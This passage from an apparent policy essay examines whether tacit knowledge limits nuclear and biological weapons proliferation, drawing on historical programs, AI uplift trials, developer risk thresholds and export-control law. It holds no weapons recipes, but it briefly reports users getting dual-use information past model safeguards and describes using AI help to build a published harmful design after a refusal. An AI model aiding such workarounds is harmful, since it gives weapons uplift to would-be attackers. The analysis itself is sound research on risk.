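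Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, gave it a detailed diagram and description of the first American bomb. Soviet scientists, none of whom had worked on the original, chose to copy it because that seemed safer than relying on a design of their own. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. When the chief designer, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, officials wondered why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that his scientists had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

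The documents still gave the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once, and David Holloway estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two.

Britain had experienced people as well as written information. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them helped write from memory a manual that they hoped would spare Britain most of the labor. In 1944, planners expected a British atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952, the program had more than 5,000 people, including over 1,000 working on weapons. The bomb took five years, and the British changed the design during that time.

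Britain took a year longer than the Soviet Union even though its team had more personal experience, partly because it had less money and other government departments were slow to release skilled staff. The time a country took is therefore a poor measure of how much tacit knowledge it lacked.

Pakistan reportedly received a complete, proven bomb design from China, but its scientists still took several years to master it. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article for the CIA's journal, Dennis judged that the design had hardly sped up Pakistan's program.

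Even inside the United States, access to documents did not guarantee success. Livermore opened in 1952 with access to the written knowledge of Los Alamos, and its first two bombs failed. The first explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. These failures are weak evidence about how hard it is to copy a proven design, though, because Livermore had deliberately tried something new.

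MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that every foreign program they knew of seemed to have succeeded in its first nuclear test, which is awkward for their argument. (North Korea's first test, in 2006, was much weaker than expected.) Governments that kept working did acquire the tacit knowledge they needed, though doing so may have been hard.

### How far the argument goes

MacKenzie and Spinardi list several other reasons for caution. Many of the designers they interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a motive to stress judgment that only testing could maintain. But the minority who favored a ban also thought tacit knowledge mattered, as did the laboratories' computer specialists. Most interviewees had spent their careers on sophisticated weapons with small margins for error, and a simpler weapon would tolerate larger errors. Foreign programs also had to produce fissile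 material while they worked on a design, so nobody knows how long the design work would have taken by itself.

A new nuclear weapons program can also get tacit knowledge from outside weapons work. The most important source is the nuclear power industry, because its engineers learn to handle nuclear materials and predict their behavior.

The two sociologists also could not rule out that a group that already had fissile material might build a crude weapon with little skill. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that this was possible. He later co-authored a more cautious analysis, which stressed how many kinds of expertise the group would need.

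Machines can sometimes replace tacit knowledge. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Companies later built that skill into machines, and a laboratory can now buy one and train someone to use it. A step whose difficulty once protected against misuse can become routine in this way, even if nobody publishes a new design.

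Missing skills slowed Iraq's weapons program despite its ample resources. According to *Wasting Assets*, a 1997 London Review of Books article by MacKenzie, the program employed up to 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers, searched all the available literature and found Western companies willing to sell it equipment. Progress was still slow, partly because people could not learn to use the imported equipment quickly enough. By 1991, Iraq had produced at least five successively better bomb designs, but no final one. Missing skills explain only part of the delay, because Israel's attack on Iraq's reactor and the poor management described earlier also slowed the program.

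Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a determined program, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. The delay varies a great deal. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, reports that many of Iran's centrifuges destroyed themselves even though its engineers had received plenty of information about how to build them. The engineers traced the problem to a small mistake in how technicians handled the parts. Finding it by trial and error probably delayed the program by only weeks.

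Carrigan found that successful weapons programs almost never recruited foreigners for important work. To fill such gaps, they sent their own scientists abroad to train, often for a civilian energy program, and then brought them home. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its unemployed weapons scientists would go to work for countries such as Libya and North Korea, but Carrigan found that this exodus never happened. There are exceptions, such as Iran, which Dennis writes apparently brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist as an instructor.

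Later research has also examined what happens to tacit knowledge when an established program changes. Benjamin Sims and Christopher Henke described in 2012 how US weapons experts rebuilt their credibility after nuclear testing stopped in 1992, with computer simulation taking a larger role. Their account suggests that an institution can adapt its expertise instead of losing it, but it concerns laboratories with decades of experience and test data, which a newcomer would not have. The idea of uninvention also persists in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023), which includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

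### Three physicists and the open literature

In the Nth Country Experiment, the Livermore laboratory tested whether a few capable physicists could design a nuclear weapon without secret information. The name referred to the unknown next country to get the bomb. The experiment began in 1964 with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates (National Security Archive, 2025). Robert Selden joined the next year, and Pipkorn left before the end.

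They could use published literature and unclassified computing help. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through a facial expression. The work lasted until April 1967 and took about three person-years.

A State Department notice described the experiment's result as "a workable nuclear weapons design," but the government has withheld the detailed conclusions, and the surviving evidence is less clear. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear weapons, cites surviving comments from two official reviewers, who wrote that Livermore's own calculations disagreed with some of the physicists' figures and that confidence in the expected explosive power seemed unwarranted. Dobson recalled decades later that a senior Livermore designer had told them the bomb would have been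 of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein considers that phrase too vague to settle the matter.

Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) draws the much stronger conclusion that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a nuclear weapon. James Frank, who edited the official report, didn't think just any three physicists could have done it. These three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also had help that a country working alone would not have had. When they wanted to test something, they could describe the test in writing, and anonymous weapons designers would calculate the result and send it back.

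The three physicists never had to produce fissile material, manufacture parts or assemble anything, and nobody built their bomb. Their work took three person-years, while real programs took thousands. If their design was sound, a similar one would have saved a new weapons program only a tiny share of the total effort. A proven design would be worth more, because its recipients would also know that it had worked.

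### When a country can't use the help

Libya had documents and equipment but too few people who could use them. It bought centrifuge components and a weapon design from the Khan network, then gave up its program in December 2003 without having enriched uranium on any useful scale. Its officials told the IAEA that nobody in Libya had the expertise to evaluate the weapon documents. They had reason to play down the program, but inspectors also found that most of the centrifuge components were still unassembled.

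Dennis doubts that a complete set of equipment would have been enough either. Libya would have had to rely on its supplier for all the necessary skills, and Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had already bought advanced conventional weapons that nobody in his armed forces could operate. But Libya stopped before it had tried everything, so we can't conclude from its history that it would never have succeeded.

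Foreign help can even slow a weapons program. Alexander Montgomery, one of the two political scientists who rated the American intelligence assessments, argued this in *Stop Helping Me*, a 2013 chapter. For example, engineers might spend years trying to reproduce a foreign machine that is too demanding for their factories, when they could have built a simpler one of their own. Managers might also rely on a supplier who then withdraws, leaving the country without the expertise its people would have gained by developing the technology at home.

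Iran's slow progress with the drawings and parts from Khan's network may be an example, although secrecy, politics or a lack of urgency could also explain some of the delay.

Montgomery's finding seems to conflict with Kroenig's estimate that sensitive assistance made countries much more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Both could be right if help greatly sped up a few capable programs and hindered several weaker ones, which is consistent with most of Kroenig's recipients having no bomb by 2000. Selection bias is also a problem, and this time it makes help look less useful than it is. The countries least able to develop a technology themselves have the most reason to buy it, so recipients could be slower than other countries even if the help always saved them time.

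In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Jacques Hymans writes that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects that governments started after 1970 have definitively failed. He attributes much of the difference between programs to management. He argues that scientists and engineers do their best work when they can follow the standards of their profession, and that rulers in many developing countries frustrate their own plans by interfering and undermining those standards.

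Hymans contrasts China with Yugoslavia. According to a Carnegie Endowment review (2013), Mao Zedong gave China's bomb the highest priority and left its management to a gifted organizer, Nie Rongzhen. The Soviet Union had trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers before it withdrew its experts in 1960, and China tested a bomb four years later. Yugoslavia's nuclear program, which began in the 1940s, was badly organized and lost talented people to the West. Its leader, Josip Broz Tito, ordered his generals to build a bomb after India's 1974 test, but they never did.

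Differences in management could explain why similar documents were useful in one country and wasted in another. But knowing whether a project succeeded can easily bias an analyst's judgment of how well it was managed. To use the theory for prediction, the analyst would have to make that judgment before knowing the outcome.

### Countries that developed the technology themselves

The history of the gas centrifuge is the strongest evidence against relying on a skill barrier. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former State Department adviser, studied 21 centrifuge programs and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he concludes that technology was once a real barrier to building centrifuges, but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

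Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and technical resources, which many of today's developing countries could match, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). The technology needed for nuclear weapons had hardly changed, while ordinary engineering and manufacturing had improved everywhere. Kemp argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that the basic centrifuge was within reach of nearly all states, even without foreign help or goods that export controls could block.

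This is a more serious challenge than the Nth Country Experiment because it concerns fissile material, the hardest part of getting a bomb, and because these teams built real machines. They also needed tacit knowledge, but they gained it through practice rather than from foreign experts.

The result supports only limited conclusions. A country that starts a centrifuge program probably has capable engineers already, so the success rate among those that tried may not apply to other countries. Directors also have some reason to exaggerate how much their teams did alone. And supplying a weapons program requires running a plant with enough centrifuges, which takes more than building one that works.

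Kemp thinks the one requirement that remains difficult is knowing how to run a research and development program. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries whose own institutions held them back, much as Hymans would expect. Technical barriers can make such weaknesses worse, so he expects restrictions on supply to matter for a small group of countries. For the others, he wants governments to focus on weakening states' motives for seeking nuclear weapons, by reducing threats to their security and making the bomb less prestigious. In his view, controls on half-century-old technology "cannot possibly hold up forever."

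Kemp's history also bears on how much risk sharing a design adds. A design mostly saves time for a country that could develop the technology itself, and it adds little for a country too badly organized to use it. It adds the most for recipients in between, who have the skill to use the design but would struggle to produce it.

As an invented example, suppose a design raises a weak group's chance of finishing some harmful project within ten years from 1 to 2 percent, a moderately skilled group's from 20 to 50 percent, and a very capable group's from 90 to 95 percent. The design doubles the weak group's chance, but that adds only 1 percentage point, compared with 30 for the moderately skilled group. However, if there are a hundred weak groups for every moderately skilled one, the weak groups would account for more of the added risk.

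### Where a document helps

The value of a document depends on which stage of the work is holding its recipient back.

| Stage | Help from a document | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what is possible and choosing an approach | Much | The Soviet team tried fewer approaches than the Americans had |
| Producing a design on paper | Much | A proven design replaces years of calculation, though for only a few people |
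| Deciding what equipment to buy | Much | Pakistan's buyers knew what to ask for |
| Making parts and getting equipment to work | Little | Soviet, British and Iranian engineers still had to learn by trial and error |
| Judging whether a changed or untested design will work | Little | American designers needed years of practice, even with computer models |
| Obtaining scarce material and money | Not at all | The Nth Country physicists never had to face this stage |
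| Organizing and managing the people | Not at all | Libya could not use what it had bought |

The "little" ratings apply to documents describing devices as hard to make as the original. A new design could be easier to make. If it replaced a skilled step with a machine that anyone can buy, as happened with copying DNA, the document would help much more at that step. It still wouldn't provide scarce materials, unless the design was for a way to produce them.

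## Do AI systems lower the skill barrier?

Unlike a set of plans, an AI system can answer follow-up questions when a builder gets stuck. Suppose someone builds the key-copying machine from the apartment block, and its keys keep jamming in the lock, a problem the plans don't cover. An AI system can examine a photo of a bad key, ask which cutter the builder bought, and suggest what went wrong. If the local shops don't stock a part, it can adapt the plans to use one they do. The Soviet and Iranian engineers who worked from documents had to solve such problems mostly by trial and error.

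The Belfer Center warns that language models can help people troubleshoot and substitute for tacit knowledge that once took decades to acquire. Most of the evidence comes from biology, where skill is often a bigger obstacle than materials.

### Can an AI put tacit knowledge into words?

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the paper, they break tacit knowledge down into separate abilities and argue that an AI could explain many of them in words, which would make that knowledge no longer tacit.

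Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who set off a homemade bomb in Oslo in 2011. Breivik had no real scientific training. He learned from the internet, chose between alternatives when the instructions didn't fit his situation, and worked through repeated failures. They consider his chemistry more complicated than much laboratory work with viruses.

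Breivik's case shows that one determined person managed without a teacher, but not how many others tried and failed. He had no AI, so the case is not direct evidence of what AI adds. It also fits the traditional view better than it first appears to, since he gained much of his skill through practice.

Brent and McKelvey also asked three AI models from 2024 how to recover a live virus from synthetic DNA, and judged the advice accurate. They conclude that such models can already guide a motivated user toward a biological weapon. But they checked only the advice, and a novice might still be unable to carry it out.

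Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the opposite case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (Georgetown Journal of International Affairs). Without naming Brent and McKelvey, she criticizes analysts who reduce tacit knowledge to tips that an expert could write down. Some personal skill is unconscious, so an expert may not know that a particular habit makes an experiment work. A team also has knowledge that no single member has, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Organizations have their own ways of working, which can help or hinder learning.

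Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Its designers sent extensive instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the staff there couldn't produce it until some of the designers came to work with them. Adapting the process to the site then took three more years of testing, and the finished weapon still differed from the original.

An AI could conceivably do some of what those visitors did, such as answering questions and suggesting changes to suit local equipment. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a beginner can't tell good suggestions from bad ones. A beginner may also fail to mention the one local condition that matters, and the AI can't adjust for it without that information. She adds that producing a dangerous organism is only an early stage of making a weapon, and each later stage needs different skills. This is a strong objection to treating one successful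 laboratory step as a finished weapon, but Stepnogorsk was an industrial plant, and a small group might attempt something much simpler.

This dispute is partly about what "tacit knowledge" means. If it means knowledge that can't be put into words, no chatbot can pass it on, however good it becomes. But an AI could still help people acquire a skill faster by telling them what to practice and why an attempt failed. Experiments are needed to measure how much faster.

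### A trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, AI models were beating biology experts on written tests. One OpenAI model outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models could help beginners in a real laboratory.

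The study included 153 people from around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. They all had four hours of training in using AI, then were randomly split into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally stop dangerous biology questions. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

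The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring small amounts of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. Together, these tasks resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers provided an equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. Participants had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

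The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Grew the cells, everyone | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 0.059 |
| Grew the cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

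The AI group was 0.79 times as likely to complete the core tasks (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial had only nine completions in total, too few to determine whether AI raised or lowered the completion rate. The result is compatible with AI cutting that rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The researchers had expected far more people to finish, and planned the trial around completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rate they saw without AI, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of finishing only about 36 percent of the time.

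Several secondary results suggest that AI did help. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and grew the cells about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group reached each step, except for finishing the DNA task.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit was about 86 percent. This analysis uses more of the data than the main outcome, but the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

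The significant result for growing cells also needs some caution. It leaves out people who missed sessions, and those who stayed may differ from those who left. The test was also one-sided, so it looked only for a benefit from AI. Testing for a difference in either direction would roughly double the *p*-value, to about 0.05.

More than half of the group without AI managed to grow cells. This had looked like a good test of tacit knowledge, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to recognize healthy cells from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. So some of the barrier posed by tacit knowledge was lower than experts had assumed, even without AI.

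Participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photo for the AI to examine, although heavier users did no better at growing cells. A real attacker could take longer than eight weeks and practice at home, which the trial prohibited, but would also have to set up a laboratory and obtain the materials.

The result surprised most of the specialists and experienced forecasters who had tried to predict it. On average, they had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together once they had seen the results and one another's forecasts. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift,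 a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. That increase is much smaller than the uplift, which makes sense because an outbreak also requires somebody who wants to cause one.

### Did the novices lack skill or good advice?

A later study of the participants' conversations with the AI suggests that both poor advice and inexperience with lab work held them back. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans et al., 2026) reports a joint analysis by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. It focuses on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces and a method for joining them before doing any work by hand.

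Sixty people in the AI group requested materials for this task, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. But many had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person used in the final attempt. Twenty-seven used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore up to 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent based on the original count.

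If all 60 people had made the right choices and then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts and handle badly worded questions better, so the trial is a poor guide to what current models can do. The finding doesn't show how many novices would succeed with these models, since novices who get better advice on one task might just get stuck on the next.

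METR's commentary, by one of the people who ran the trial, notes that four new leading models appeared during the trial. It recommends new trials about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but METR considers finding capable staff a bigger obstacle than the money.

AI has had a much larger effect on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The AI models often did better alone than with a novice using them. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

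### What developers found in 2026

AI companies now test whether their own models could help people make weapons. Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical risk, CB-1 and CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that a model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and that a model at CB-2 could do the work of the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

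In September 2026, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 later that month, in that model's *System Card* (2026). Opus 5.5 had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and Anthropic wrote that these limit the model's ability to replace scarce experts.

In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to the threshold for novel weapons, so findings from before and after the change may not be directly comparable.

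The CB-1 finding and the result of Hong's trial may both be right, even though they seem to conflict. The CB-1 finding concerns models released about a year later, and "meaningfully help" is an easier standard than completing three difficult tasks. It is also a company's judgment about its own product, while Hong and colleagues counted what people achieved. A company might play down a risk to protect its sales, or err on the side of caution because it can add safeguards.

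These findings describe what a model can do, which may be more than the public can get from it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos.

Some people who ask AI for dangerous help are experts. According to Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, Anthropic disclosed that it had caught several scientists and state-backed research groups using Claude for potentially dangerous biological research. Trained users can recognize bad advice and ask better questions, so they might gain more from AI than Hong's novices did, although they also have less to learn. In its commentary, METR calls for trials with teams of experts, which it expects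 to be much harder to run.

### A model of nuclear concealment

There is little systematic research on how AI might help build nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, therefore built a mathematical model of a race between states hiding a weapons program and the inspectors and intelligence agencies looking for it. They expect AI to help both sides, but worry that companies will improve general-purpose AI faster than governments improve detection.

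The model gives each side a score. Concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50, so the gap, which is concealment minus detection, starts at −30. The gap determines the chance that someone detects a secret program:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

Detection is almost certain when the concealment score is 30 points behind. The chance of detection is 55 percent when the scores are equal and about 12 percent when concealment is ten points ahead, and it never falls below 10 percent.

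Concealment then grows quickly at first and levels off toward 120, a ceiling that represents limits on materials and production. Detection improves in steps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, because governments have tended to upgrade it after a crisis. In the slowest of the three AI scenarios, concealment overtakes detection after just over six years.

Allison and Herzog also assume that a state attempts a secret weapons program about once every twenty years. In an alternative version, attempts become up to four times as frequent if concealment moves far enough ahead of detection. They also tried larger and earlier upgrades that raise detection by 32 points within six years. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

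| AI progress | Usual detection | Upgraded detection | Usual detection, attempts can increase | Upgraded detection, attempts can increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (doubling in 36 months) | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive (doubling in 25 months) | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative (doubling in 7 months) | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection prevents most of the risk if AI progress is slow, but little of it if progress is very fast. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments facing fast progress would gain more from limiting the spread of the technology or reducing states' reasons to want a bomb.

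Allison and Herzog make clear that their percentages are illustrative. Nobody can measure a state's concealment in points. They chose 20 and 50 to express the common view that detection is well ahead today.

They describe the results as stable if the starting gap changes by up to 20 percent, but the slowest scenario is more sensitive. With usual detection, it produces an expected 0.17 undetected attempts in ten years. If concealment starts at 14 instead of 20, which widens the gap by 20 percent, that number falls to roughly 0.06 under their formulas.

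The assumed number of attempts matters even more. One attempt every twenty years is half an attempt per decade, and each has at least a 10 percent chance of being detected, so the expected number of undetected attempts per decade is at most 0.45. The chance of at least one undetected attempt therefore can't exceed about 36 percent, however good AI becomes. The fastest scenario almost reaches this limit, at 33 percent. It rises to 76 percent only because of the assumption that more states would try if concealment improved.

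The growth rates are also a guess when applied to nuclear work. Allison and Herzog took the seven-month doubling time from a trend in AI capabilities, and no study has shown that hiding an enrichment plant gets easier at the same pace. Hong's trial is a reason to doubt that it does, because models that beat experts on written tests made much less difference in a laboratory.

### How quickly could a state use AI?

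The model counts undetected attempts, but some states would hide a program and still fail to build a bomb. Alexander Montgomery had argued that foreign help can slow a weapons program, and in 2025 he extended his doubts to new technology. According to Allison and Herzog's summary, he thinks states may struggle to adopt emerging technologies and fit them into a nuclear program. Complicated equipment, missing tacit knowledge and weak institutions slowed states in the past, and he expects similar problems with AI.

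Allison and Herzog reply that Montgomery's examples are mostly about hardware. AI is cheap and already widely used, so a state would have plenty of people who know how to work with it. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced drones became the core of the country's military drone operations.

The comparison works for skill in using the technology, but a drone racer already had most of the abilities that a military drone pilot needs. Someone who uses AI well at a bank doesn't know how to run an enrichment plant, and would struggle to recognize a wrong answer about one. AI also wouldn't stop a ruler from interfering with the scientists, which Hymans considers a main cause of failure. But an AI that answers questions in ordinary language is much easier to adopt than a shipment of unfamiliar machines, and Montgomery's historical cases include nothing like it. Neither side has an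 example of a weapons program that has used AI extensively, so both argue from analogy.

### Help with ordinary work

The people in Hong's trial did harmless tasks, but the researchers chose those tasks because they resemble dangerous work, and Zhang and colleagues chose theirs for the same reason. The developers' thresholds and the RAND dialogues also concern people who want help with something dangerous. Someone who receives a benign design may only want to build it, so studies of ordinary work are more relevant to whether that person could do so.

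Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, gave a random selection of 673 German IT apprentices access to AI. On tasks beyond their training, AI raised their productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points and didn't reduce their immediate understanding of the work. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, ran a similar experiment with 573 consultants on data science problems that ChatGPT couldn't solve by itself. Consultants with AI did better than those without it, but not as well as expert data scientists. Afterwards they were no better at answering technical questions on their own.

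If that pattern holds for engineering, a group that relied on an AI for its latent capability could lose much of that capability if it lost access to the model, unless it had its own copy. By contrast, Iraq and Iran gained latent capability by training scientists abroad, and those scientists kept their skills when the foreign help ended.

Both experiments took place on a screen. Researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Judgment is part of the difficulty. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the scoring criteria. These criteria came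 from what the laboratory had decided, so a different but sensible choice could also score badly. A one-sentence hint showed that the agents often had the relevant knowledge but hadn't applied it.

Machines may do some of the work that would otherwise require manual skill. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for a laboratory's robots and instruments, while people designed the experiments and operated the bench. In the Georgia circuit-board project, robots built the whole board. But a recipient would need access to such machines, which can do only some kinds of work.

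AI help with building could make sharing a design more or less dangerous. In the earlier invented example, a design raised a moderately skilled group's chance of finishing a harmful project from 20 to 50 percent. If the group also had an AI that was good at solving construction problems but couldn't produce the design, its chance might be 25 percent without the design and 75 percent with it, so sharing would add 50 percentage points instead of 30. If the AI could also produce the design, the group's chance might be 75 percent either way, and sharing would add almost nothing.

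Sharing a design would make a difference if an AI refused to produce it for a group with an obvious harmful purpose. The group could still download the published version and ask the AI for help building it, and if the design looks harmless, the questions would too.

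## Can export controls and secrecy hold back a design?

Export controls are laws that require permission to send listed goods, software or technical information abroad. They cover designs, so an American engineer may need a license to email a design to a colleague in another country. But the engineer usually needs no license to post the same file on a public website, where that colleague and everyone else can read it.

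### How the law treats information

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of dual-use items. It keeps a long list of goods, software and technology. Whether an export needs a license depends mainly on the item and its destination. For more sensitive subjects, the State Department controls weapons and the Energy Department controls technology for producing fissile material. Varnum points out that American companies can share some of that technology as information if the Energy Secretary authorizes it, without the cooperation agreement that selling a reactor requires.

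Information is harder to stop at a border than physical goods because it can leave a country in many ways. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, sending a controlled file abroad is an export. Explaining controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States also counts, as does letting that person inspect a machine closely enough to learn how it works. BIS calls these last two cases "deemed exports" to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

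In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, of violating the State Department's export rules by letting graduate students from China and Iran work with technical data from an Air Force drone project. He received a four-year prison sentence.

A control list can name only technology that officials already recognize as dangerous. BIS can temporarily control something new while it decides how to classify it, as it did in 2020 with AI software for analyzing satellite images. It also has catch-all rules for unlisted items. One of them, eCFR's *§ 744.2 Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, requires a license for even an ordinary item if the exporter knows, or is aware of a high probability, that the recipient will use it for nuclear explosives, enrichment or reprocessing. The rule exempts exports to a group of mostly allied countries. BIS can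 also notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export needs a license.

These rules depend on someone recognizing the danger. The owner of the garage fusion generator in Wentworth's story did not know it could become a bomb, and officials who had never seen the plans could not have sent a warning letter.

The biggest exemptions are deliberate and protect free speech and open science. BIS does not control published information, the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, or the contents of regular university courses. Most information in published patents is exempt too. Research loses its exemption if the scientists agree to keep the results secret. The exemptions also fit a policy that President Ronald Reagan adopted in 1985, which says the government should classify federally funded basic research if it needs control and otherwise leave it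 unrestricted. The European Union and the Nuclear Suppliers Group make similar exceptions for basic research and information in the public domain.

### From private file to public posting

Suppose an engineer in Ohio uses an AI system to design the cheap workshop machine from the earlier example. The table shows how the Commerce Department's rules would usually apply. Embargoes and blacklists of particular recipients can add limits.

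| What the engineer does | If the machine is not on the control list | If the machine is on the control list |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the file at home | No license | No license |
| Emails it to a company in Brazil | Usually no license | May need a license |
| Explains it to a visiting Brazilian engineer | Usually no license | May need a license |
| Sends it to a foreign customer known to be enriching uranium | Needs a license, unless the country is exempt | Needs a license, unless the country is exempt and the list requires none |
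| Teaches it in a regular university course | No license | No license |
| Submits it to a journal for publication | No license | No license |
| Posts it on a public website | No license | No license |

Export controls stop applying to the file once the engineer posts it publicly. The catch-all rule covers only items subject to the regulations, which published information is not. The customer who enriches uranium can therefore download plans that the engineer would have needed a license to send directly.

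The engineer could still break the law by helping that customer afterwards. BIS also restricts what Americans may do to support foreign nuclear weapons programs, even if they export nothing. Answering the customer's questions or visiting the workshop could require a license even though the plans are public. This restriction covers some of the tacit knowledge that the plans leave out, which may be worth more to the customer than the plans themselves.

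Nobody reviews the engineer's decision to post. A patent application would give the government one chance to review the design, because the US patent office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies and can order an inventor to keep an invention secret. About 6,000 such orders are in force. But an engineer who wants to give a design away has no reason to apply for a patent, and most people who ask an AI for a design probably never will.

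### Information that is secret from birth

US law treats some nuclear information much more strictly. Information usually becomes a government secret only when an official classifies it. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain nuclear information is "restricted data" from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person has never seen a classified document. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine.

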